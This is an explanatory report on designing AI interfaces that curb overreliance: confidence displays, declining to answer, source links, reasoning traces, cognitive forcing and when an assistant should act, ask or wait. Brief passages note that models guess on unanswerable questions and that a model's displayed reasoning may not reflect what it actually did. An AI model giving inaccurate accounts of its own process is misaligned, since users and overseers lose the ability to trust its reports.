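A long answer may contain one wrong statement among many sound ones. Highlighting the doubtful words lets the user check those instead of the whole text. However, *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding doubtful passages, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. It also explains that methods that compare several answers miss a false claim if the model repeats it every time, because they find no disagreement. An email assistant that always takes the date from the oldest message would produce this kind of error.

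*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail for showing an AI's uncertainty. 192 people with university degrees answered eight hard medical questions, and the AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the other three groups saw either a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on doubtful words.

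Shading the words made people agree with the AI 73% of the time instead of 67%. With the diagram, people opened a source link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people judged reliability from the diagram alone. With the bar, people accepted right answers about 77% of the time, down from about 83%, and accepted wrong ones no less often, though these differences could be due to chance. None of the displays improved accuracy, but with 48 people in each group the study could have missed a modest benefit.

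The shading used the model's word probabilities, which may explain part of the result. A model can give a correct word a low probability because a synonym would fit as well, and give a false date a high one, so the correct word turns red and the false date doesn't. Better marking can reduce overreliance, but Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts did so and also made people reject more correct answers.

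The email assistant's team would do better to mark details that software can check. If a date in the draft appears nowhere in the thread, the interface can highlight it and label it "not found in this thread". It should not put a green tick on everything else.

### Declining to answer

When the system has too little information to answer, it can tell the user with a message such as "I can't find a delivery date in this thread." This protects her from a wrong answer without making her interpret a confidence score. It is the right choice when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The assistant should still do as much of the task as it can. If only the date is missing, it can draft the reply and leave a blank for the date, so the user doesn't have to write the whole reply herself.

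This only works if the model declines to answer when it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the firm Artificial Analysis. It reported that, at the test's launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 67% of the questions right. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly.

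Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and any guesses they make on the other 40 are wrong. The first guesses on 60% of those 40, giving 24 wrong answers and declining 16 times, so about 71% of its answers are right. The second guesses on only 5%, giving two wrong answers, so about 97% of its answers are right. Users can rely on the second model's answers with far less checking, even though both models can correctly answer the same number of questions.

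A low guessing rate is not enough to recommend a model, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer nearly every question. In the September results, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The test also covers facts that a model has to recall from memory, while an email assistant can look facts up in the mailbox. The team should therefore run its own version, asking about delivery dates in email threads that contain none, and count how often the assistant gives a date anyway.

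## Explaining an output so that users can check it

A confidence display can show the email assistant's user that a delivery date is doubtful, but she still has to find out whether the date is right. An explanation helps if it gives her something she can check quickly. Many explanations only make an answer sound reasonable, and people who read them often accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

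Products explain their outputs in five main ways:

- **Factors behind a prediction** are the parts of the input that counted most, often highlighted words. An inbox that marks an email as urgent could list "from a client" and "mentions today".
- **A written reason** argues for the answer in ordinary sentences, such as "Delivery is on Thursday because Anna confirmed it after the warehouse changed its schedule."
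- **A reasoning trace** is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Products may show all of it or a summary.
- **A source link** leads to the document behind a claim, ideally to the exact passage.
- **Side-by-side answers** let the user compare several outputs, or the case for and against one.

### What a check is worth to the user

Suppose 10% of the assistant's drafts contain a wrong date, and each wrong date that reaches a client costs 30 minutes of apologies and rearranging. If a check finds 90% of the errors, it saves on average:

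0.10 × 30 minutes × 0.90 = 2.7 minutes

A link that opens the exact sentence in the client's email is worth opening because it takes a minute to use, but a link to a long report that takes ten minutes to search is not. Each total in the table is the user's time plus the expected loss from undetected errors. The totals are based on the assumption that she could find the date herself in five minutes without making a mistake, and they leave out the time she needs to fix an error.

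| What the user does | Her time | Expected cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the draft unchecked | 0 min | 3.0 min | 3.0 min |
| Opens the exact passage | 1 min | 0.3 min | 1.3 min |
| Searches the long report | 10 min | 0.3 min | 10.3 min |
| Finds the date herself | 5 min | 0 min | 5.0 min |

Without a link to the source passage, the user's easiest option is to send the draft unchecked. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easier than both redoing the task and trusting the system blindly.

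Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much time an error wastes and how often the model is wrong. Searching the long report becomes worthwhile once an error wastes more than about 111 minutes. If the model improves so that only 2% of drafts are wrong, a check saves just 32 seconds on average, so even opening the link, which takes a minute, is no longer worthwhile. As models improve, checks therefore have to get faster to stay worthwhile. The assistant could quote the client's sentence under the date, so that checking takes a few seconds.

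Few people do this calculation before pressing Send, and most don't know the error rate. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people do weigh the effort of checking against the possible benefit. They proposed this because earlier experiments had repeatedly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance.

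### When explanations reduce overreliance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports one of those earlier experiments. In it, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so the two had a real chance to correct each other's mistakes. Some people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a written reason.

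On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. With beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most readers could easily spot the AI's mistakes. When people described how they had used the AI, only 5% mentioned using an explanation to check its reasoning.

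Vasconcelos and colleagues got a different result with mazes. An AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and for some participants it also highlighted the path. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, which took a lot of effort to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits.

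People accepted more wrong exits when the researchers wrote the path out as directions ("left, left, up") than when they highlighted it. The written directions were no better than having no explanation. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could earn more for being right.

These findings are compatible because the explanations saved different amounts of work. Highlighted words in a beer review are not enough to tell whether the review is positive, so a careful person still has to read it, which takes about 17 seconds. Judging an argument about a logic question takes nearly as much thought as answering the question. In a large maze, though, following a highlighted path to see whether it hits a wall is much faster than finding the way out.

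The maze task made explanations unusually easy to check, because every wrong one contained a visible error. If the email assistant misreads a thread, its written reason may look correct. The assistant should therefore show the client's own sentence, which would expose the error.

### Written reasons compared with sources

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both written reasons and source links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time.

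| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Written reason | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Written reasons raised agreement in both columns. Source links had the desired effect of raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

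Participants still gave the highest ratings to answers with both. This result is consistent with the earlier survey in which nearly everyone preferred a product whose explanation they had never seen.

Whether to add a written reason to the links depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment the reason gained 6.5 correct decisions for every 100 right answers and lost 8.7 for every 100 wrong ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, it is worth adding when the share of right answers is above:

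8.7 ÷ (6.5 + 8.7) ≈ 57%

If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the accuracy threshold for including an argument rises to about 93%. An assistant that gets 90% of delivery dates right falls below this, so it should show the source without an argument for the date. The threshold comes from trivia questions, so it is only a rough guide.

Some explanations accidentally helped people reject wrong answers by contradicting themselves. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. The answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, so Brazil has roughly half of the continent's people. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Kim and colleagues suggest that products could detect contradictions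 and highlight them. Highlighting would probably be needed, since people still accepted most of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations.

### Whether people open the sources

In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Some of this difference may be because more careful people chose to click.

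Even so, 63% of the people who opened a source for a wrong answer got the question wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. The links led to whole web pages, such as an encyclopedia entry on Brazil, so readers had to find the right figure and compare it with another. A link to the exact passage would have saved them some of that work.

People use sources far more when the sources are easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, people clicked 10% to 28% of the time.

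Convenience may not explain the whole difference. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, and their only task was to evaluate the AI. The experiment had no comparison group that got ordinary links. Still, participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, so they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well.

Some participants also saw a written reason for the verdict or for the AI's uncertainty. These reasons did not change how often people followed the AI, but they reduced reading. Without a reason, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% with one. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of the AI's uncertainty similarly reduced link clicks. A team that wants users to read the source should put it above any written reason, or show the reason only on request.

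Participants also complained that they could not see who had written the evidence. Some looked for other signs of credibility and gave more weight to documents with statistics. The email assistant should therefore show the sender and date beside each quoted sentence. The date is especially useful when a thread contains both an old delivery date and a new one.

Linking every claim to its evidence does not guarantee better decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that did this for answers about academic research. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The study was too small to rule out a modest change.

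### Naming a source is not the same as showing it

In everyday conversations, chatbots refer to sources much more often than they link to them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* analysed 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 31.9% of them, the chatbot referred to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers used word lists to detect references to authorities and the saved conversations may have lost some links.

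Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies. Others may have checked elsewhere, but the records don't include clicks or searches, so they wouldn't show this. An email assistant that writes "as Anna confirmed" should link to Anna's confirmation or leave the phrase out.

Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), which found that answers frequently contained inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. A link to an irrelevant page may do more harm than a missing link, because people who never open it may take it as a sign of quality. Several of Kim's participants said that answers with sources seemed more credible, and some treated a missing link as a warning.

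A team can audit its own product by sampling links and having someone read each passage beside the claim it should support. The passage must support that specific claim; a working link to a page on the right subject is not enough. For a delivery date, the passage must give that date for that delivery, and no later message may have changed it. Even if a reviewer checks a sample of 60 links and finds no errors, up to about 5% of all the links could still be wrong.

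### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace helps users find a faulty step because they can follow the model's work step by step. It is less useful for deciding whether to accept an answer, particularly when the model lacks a fact that the user knows.

In Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 people looked for errors in AI reasoning presented in six formats. The researchers had planted a mistake in some of the examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the planted mistakes and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct examples. With a format that set out a plan and then carried it out, they located only 57.1% and wrongly reported an error in 19.2%, yet this format was the most popular.

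Each person checked each format only once, so small differences between formats mean little. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, whereas someone in a hurry to send an email may never read the steps.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured acceptance instead. They showed people answers to hard maths and science questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Half the answers were wrong, and each of five groups saw a different display:

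| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Written reason for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The full trace led people to accept more right answers but hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted. Palod and colleagues write that only the display of arguments for and against helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but in their figures the summary did too, though by less. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. Showing both sides is a promising design that needs a larger test.

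*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that showing an AI's reasoning can do harm. In the experiment, 752 people used an AI's advice to decide which job candidates to hire. In the second half, participants saw a rating of each candidate's personality fit and knew that the AI did not have it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw none of its reasoning, and over 81% of the time when they saw a short or long version of it.

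The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the AI's reasoning was not shown, but by only 16.2 with a short version of the reasoning and 15.0 with a long one. Showing the reasoning could have a similar effect in an email assistant. If Anna has told the user by phone that the delivery has moved to Friday, a careful analysis of the email thread may still persuade the user that it is on Thursday. Every step of the analysis can be correct, because the assistant had no access to the phone call. A short note such as "based on emails up to Monday" might be more useful than the full reasoning.

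People may also judge reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people read AI reasoning about moral situations, some of which contained deliberate omissions, contradictions or fabrications. They tended to trust the reasoning when they agreed with the outcome, even when it was flawed, and a confident tone made them less critical.

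### A convincing reason may not be the real one

An explanation can also mislead users about how the system works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that produced the output.

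Palod and colleagues' experiment shows that users can mistake reasons written afterwards for a record of the AI's reasoning. A different model wrote the reasons after the first model had answered, yet participants found 83% of them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the first model's own traces. Even those traces may be incomplete or misleading, since other research has found that models do not always follow the reasoning they display.

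Kim and colleagues observed 16 people using ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it worked. A heading such as "How I found this date" would encourage that belief, so "Where this date appears" is safer.

Faithfulness matters less when the user only wants to check the answer. If Anna's latest email gives Thursday as the delivery date, that email supports the draft even if the model guessed the date. But someone who wants to predict the assistant's next mistake needs to know what it did. The product should show them the surrounding software's record of what the assistant did, such as which emails it opened, because the model's own description may be wrong. That record still would not show how the model used what it read.

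### Comparing several answers

Side-by-side answers can make checking easier by showing users where to look. Suppose the assistant writes three drafts in the background and the software compares their dates. If two drafts give Thursday and one gives Friday, the interface can show both dates with the email each came from. The user then only has to decide which date is right instead of rereading all three drafts.

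Comparing drafts, like automatically marking doubtful passages, misses a wrong date that every draft repeats. A message such as "all three drafts agree" would make that date more convincing, so the interface should report only disagreement.

The evidence for this pattern is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which inconsistencies between answers reduced overreliance, but Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from explaining the two most likely answers instead of one. Seeing a second answer may make people doubt the first without helping them choose, so each alternative needs its own evidence.

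### Choosing an explanation

A team should start with the most harmful mistake the system is likely to make, work out what a user would need to see to notice it, and show that information next to the output. The table applies this rule to common cases.

| What the user needs to check | What to show | In an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from a document | The exact passage, with its author and date | Anna's sentence under the delivery date |
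| A calculation | Plain steps with the original figures | Each item and price in a quote |
| A score or ranking | The main factors, if the user can judge them | "Urgent: from a client, due today" |
| Which of several readings is right | The alternatives, with evidence for each | Thursday and Friday, each with its email |
| A judgement with no single source | Arguments for and against | Reasons to accept or refuse a discount |

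The row on documents has the best support. The row on factors has weak support, since highlighted words brought no overall gain in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The designs in the last two rows are reasonable but still need testing with seeded errors. If none of these designs makes checking an output take less effort than doing the task again, the team should leave the explanation out, because a fluent explanation that nobody can check is likely to make wrong answers more persuasive too.

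## Making users think before they accept a suggestion

A source link doesn't help a user who never opens it, and most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened one. Some designs therefore require users to think before they can accept a suggestion, which researchers call cognitive forcing. It can lead people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but most experiments have found no gain in overall accuracy, because people also reject more of the right ones.

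### Six ways to slow acceptance

| Pattern | In an email assistant | How it interrupts quick acceptance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The user types the delivery date she expects, then sees the draft. | She has her own answer to compare with the AI's. | Work the AI was meant to save |
| Delayed display | The draft appears after 30 seconds. | She may form a view while waiting. | Waiting, even for good drafts |
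| Suggestion on request | The draft stays hidden until she clicks a button. | She has to decide that she wants help. | One click, which may become a habit |
| Partial hint | The assistant shows the relevant emails but not the date. | She has to work out the last step. | Effort, so she may ignore the hint |
| Required reason | She writes why the draft is right before sending it. | She has to look for support. | Typing, and empty reasons |
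| Second opinion | Another model or a colleague also gives a date. | A disagreement warns her of a mistake. | Reading, and needless doubt |

Friction can add a lot of time to a task. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that added friction. Writing with the ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes on average. The slowest version, which required prompts of at least 20 words and kept its replies to about half the prompt's length, took 3.41 minutes more. All six versions took longer on average than writing without AI. The version that had people answer first raised frustration the least. With all six, people felt that the text was more their own than with the ordinary chatbot, but Chen and Gero measured effort, ownership and memory, not the quality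 of the writing.

Answering first may take less extra time when the user only has to make a judgement. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites an experiment in which people took no longer when they decided before seeing the AI's answer than when they saw it from the start. They had to study the case either way. Someone who has to write a whole email before seeing the AI's draft benefits much less from the AI.

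### Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, but no overall gain

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of these patterns, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to request the suggestion, give their own answer first or wait 30 seconds.

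| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Added effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: people found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: people accepted its ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: people found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the added effort recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its suggestion. Over all the meals, though, it made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with added effort and 72% without it, although that gap could be due to chance. The three designs did not differ significantly, so a team might as well start with the easiest to build, which shows the suggestion only on request.

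People rated the designs that required more effort as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a team that chose by satisfaction scores would probably drop those designs.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, added effort raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking more. Among those who enjoy it less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The groups differed less in finding the ingredient alone, with improvements of 21 and 17 percentage points respectively. Trust fell only among people who enjoy effortful thinking more. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter designs might suit the others, who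 need more help and seem to mind the effort less.

### Partial hints and advice from language models

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school entrance exam and count the beans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered before seeing advice from GPT-4o, so the experiment tested the effect of combining other designs with answering first. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, another saw doubtful words highlighted, and a third saw a partial hint containing an argument for an answer but not the answer itself. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

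| Shown with the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Partial hint | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and partial hints made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seemed to make people reject more right advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, and no design improved it significantly in the jar task. In that task, the partial hint left out the final calculation, and the share of people who moved their estimate at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Many apparently decided that the calculation was not worth doing.

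The reminder's success is surprising because general warnings had little effect in other experiments. Each person saw it only four times, and it was the only clear success across three designs and two tasks. Bo and colleagues suspect that users would learn to ignore it.

People became more confident after wrong decisions about the logic advice than after right ones. Asking "Are you sure?" would therefore be a poor way to make users reconsider, because those who most need to may be the most confident.

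Withholding the answer may also remove information the user needs to check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, but complete solutions reduced it further.

### Newer tests and failures

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberately planted error. Before giving a final verdict, some people answered a question about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and the rest just clicked "Proceed".

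People who examined the assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who did the what-if exercise missed the most, but neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than "Proceed". People found the combination of both exercises most helpful, although it had no significant benefit either.

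Forcing designs have also failed in serious settings. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing made people follow automated advice even less critically.

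Professionals may also be less likely to accept AI suggestions uncritically. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of uncritical acceptance, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found uncritical acceptance used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. A team whose users are accountants or doctors should plant errors in the AI's suggestions and measure how often users accept them before adding steps to prevent uncritical acceptance.

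### Less reliance in writing

In those experiments, the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. Writing usually has no single right answer, so it is harder to tell whether relying less on AI is an improvement.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts with autocomplete suggestions. Before writing, some saw charts of the AI's supposed values, such as how it ranked family, work and religion. They didn't have to do anything with the charts, so this was milder than cognitive forcing.

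The AI supplied 36.4% of the final text when people did not see the charts, and 23.8% when they saw the charts before answering any questions about their own values. Two other groups answered those questions first, and one of them saw its own answers beside the AI's. Neither group's reliance on the AI fell significantly.

The group that relied less wrote texts that were less alike, and 60% of its texts included personal details, compared with 39% without the charts. This is an improvement if people want to sound like themselves. But Gao and colleagues did not measure how good the texts were or how well they expressed what the writers meant. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values in the charts, so people were not mainly rejecting opinions they disagreed with. They may have become warier of the AI in general.

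In one task, people asked a boss for two weeks' leave, and their messages stayed generic in every group. Generic messages are fine for many work emails. To find out whether people relied on the AI more appropriately, a team could ask them afterwards which accepted phrases misrepresented them and which rejected phrases they wished they had kept.

### Adding friction only where it is needed

Users who dislike friction will look for ways around it. In Chen and Gero's study, one person met the minimum prompt length by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the model had already written. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checks can become a formality, or make users more attached to a mistaken first view. Unlike participants in an experiment, customers can also switch a feature off or choose another product.

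Buçinca and colleagues propose adding friction only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This is sensible, but the few tests of it have had mixed results.

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), Collins, Chen and colleagues gave 100 people multiple-choice questions on four subjects and a button that revealed an AI's answer. For one group, a second button appeared in subjects where the person had outscored the model on a short quiz. It showed both scores and asked whether the person really wanted to see the AI's answer. This group looked at the AI's answers less often, and its accuracy did not change significantly. But it also looked less often in biology, where nobody saw the second button. Friction in one part of a product can therefore discourage people from using the AI in another part where it would help them. The researchers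 chose where to add friction by subject, not by how likely each answer was to be wrong.

Another option is to let users decide when to get a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested second opinions in a task where people judged whether film reviews were positive, with advice from an AI. When every AI answer came with a second opinion, people accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, took longer and were no more accurate. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. When people could choose to request second opinions, those who did so at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

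A product can also hide its doubtful suggestions. Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions about written cases. Hiding doubtful predictions partly offset the harm from inaccurate ones. But when clinicians learned that the AI had withheld a prediction, they more often failed to treat patients who needed it. They seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

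Selective friction also depends on knowing which outputs are doubtful. If the model's confidence is unreliable, the team can use simple rules, such as adding a step when an email to someone outside the company promises a date or a price.

### When the effort is worth it

An added step is worth its cost when:

chance the AI is wrong × extra errors caught × cost of an error

is greater than:

time per case + chance the AI is right × extra good suggestions rejected × cost of rejecting one

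Suppose an AI recommends treatments for 100 patients and ten of the recommendations are wrong. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest, very roughly, that having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion leads to 19 more correct decisions per 100 wrong suggestions and five fewer correct decisions per 100 right suggestions. Here, that would prevent about two wrong treatments but lose four or five right ones. Even ignoring the doctors' time, this is worthwhile only if a wrong treatment is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as missing a right one.

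Now suppose the hospital uses the step only for a type of case in which the AI is wrong 40% of the time. In every 100 such cases, the step would prevent about eight wrong treatments and three right ones, so it would be worthwhile even if giving a wrong treatment and missing a right one were equally harmful. High stakes alone do not justify adding the step, because rejecting good advice also does more harm when the stakes are high.

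Suppose the email assistant has the routine task of filing 100 newsletters and puts five in the wrong folder. Each mistake wastes a minute of the user's time. Confirming every choice, at ten seconds each, would take almost 17 minutes and save five at most, so the assistant should file the newsletters without asking.

A delivery date for a client falls between these cases. If 10% of drafts contain an error and each error loses 30 minutes, as assumed earlier, a step that catches an extra 19% of the errors saves about 34 seconds per draft. Writing a justification would take longer than that, but typing the expected date takes a few seconds. The software can then compare it with the date in the draft and interrupt the user only if the two dates differ.

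## Deciding when the system should act, ask or wait

Extra steps before sending make sense when the user has asked for a draft. Often she has asked for nothing, and the assistant can only guess what she wants. It can act on the guess, ask her about it or wait. In a mixed-initiative product, either the user or the system can take the lead. Horvitz proposed in 1999 that such products estimate the probability that the user wants an action, then choose the option with the highest expected value for her.

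### Horvitz's rule in seconds

Suppose a client's email mentions a delivery, and the assistant could add it to a calendar that the user shares with colleagues. If she wants the entry, this saves her 60 seconds. If she doesn't, deleting it and explaining the mistake to colleagues takes 300 seconds. A question takes 10 seconds to answer, and waiting counts as zero. If p is the probability that she wants the entry, the expected values are:

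- **Act:** 60p − 300(1 − p) = 360p − 300
- **Ask:** 60p − 10
- **Wait:** 0

Asking is better than waiting when 60p − 10 > 0, or p > 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.17. Acting is better than asking when 360p − 300 > 60p − 10, or p > 290 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.97. The assistant should therefore wait when p is below about 17%, ask when it is between 17% and 97%, and act when it is above 97%.

Now suppose an undo button removes the entry and notifies colleagues automatically, which cuts the repair to 30 seconds. The value of acting becomes 60p − 30(1 − p) = 90p − 30. This beats asking when 30p > 20, so the assistant can act once p is above 0.67. The table adds two more extreme cases.

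| Time to repair an unwanted action | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Below 8% | Never | Above 8% |
| 30 seconds | Below 17% | 17% to 67% | Above 67% |
| 300 seconds | Below 17% | 17% to 97% | Above 97% |
| 10 hours | Below 17% | 17% to 99.97% | Above 99.97% |

The easier an action is to reverse, the more initiative the system can take. If a mistake takes five seconds to fix, asking the user a question that takes ten seconds to answer wastes their time.

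The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. If she is concentrating and a question takes 40 seconds of her time instead of 10, the system should ask only when p is above 67%. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when she is absorbed in something else, and that a user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help.

### Where the rule is hard to apply

The system's estimate of p is rarely accurate, and small errors matter near the upper threshold. If the assistant estimates p at 98% but users want only 90% of such entries, acting saves 24 seconds on average, while asking would save 44.

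A system also can't ask about a rule if it has no sign that the rule exists. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 20,160 times on 48 computer tasks, using complete instructions and versions with vague or missing information. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the limits on the agent's actions were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that stayed within those limits fell by 73 points.

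Huang and colleagues judged agents by rules that some of them had never seen, so the 73-point drop does not mean that the agents were careless. But asking questions is a poor safeguard for unstated rules. The agents received no replies, and Huang and colleagues estimated that answers would have helped them complete much of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the violations. If a client's prices are confidential, the email assistant's team needs to collect that rule during setup or enforce it in software.

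A wrong action may also affect people other than the user. The 300 seconds in the example include the user's time but not the time of a driver who goes to an empty warehouse. A team that counts only its users' time will set the threshold for acting too low.

Some harms can't be undone. In the table's last row, the assistant would have to be wrong less than once in 3,600 actions, which few teams could verify. In such cases, a fixed rule to ask first is safer than relying on an estimate of p. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that such a rule need not lead to constant questions. Claude classified almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and judged only 0.8% of them, such as emailing a customer, to be irreversible. The share would be much higher for an email assistant, since sending messages is one of its main jobs.

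Finally, interruptions add up. Forty questions a day may each pass Horvitz's test, but together they take almost seven minutes, and each one breaks the user's concentration. She may also read the later ones less carefully. The assistant could save non-urgent questions for a single list at the end of the day.

### Patterns between waiting and acting

Most products need something between silence and full automation. The table applies five patterns to the calendar example.

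| Pattern | In an email assistant | When to use it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | An "Add to calendar" button beside the email | The guess is uncertain, and the user can easily ignore it | Frequent suggestions distract her |
| Clarifying question | "Is this for the Leeds order or the York order?" | The answer would change what the system does | She checks the result less carefully |
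| Preview | The finished entry, with buttons to add or edit it | A detail may be wrong, or the action is hard to reverse | She approves it without reading |
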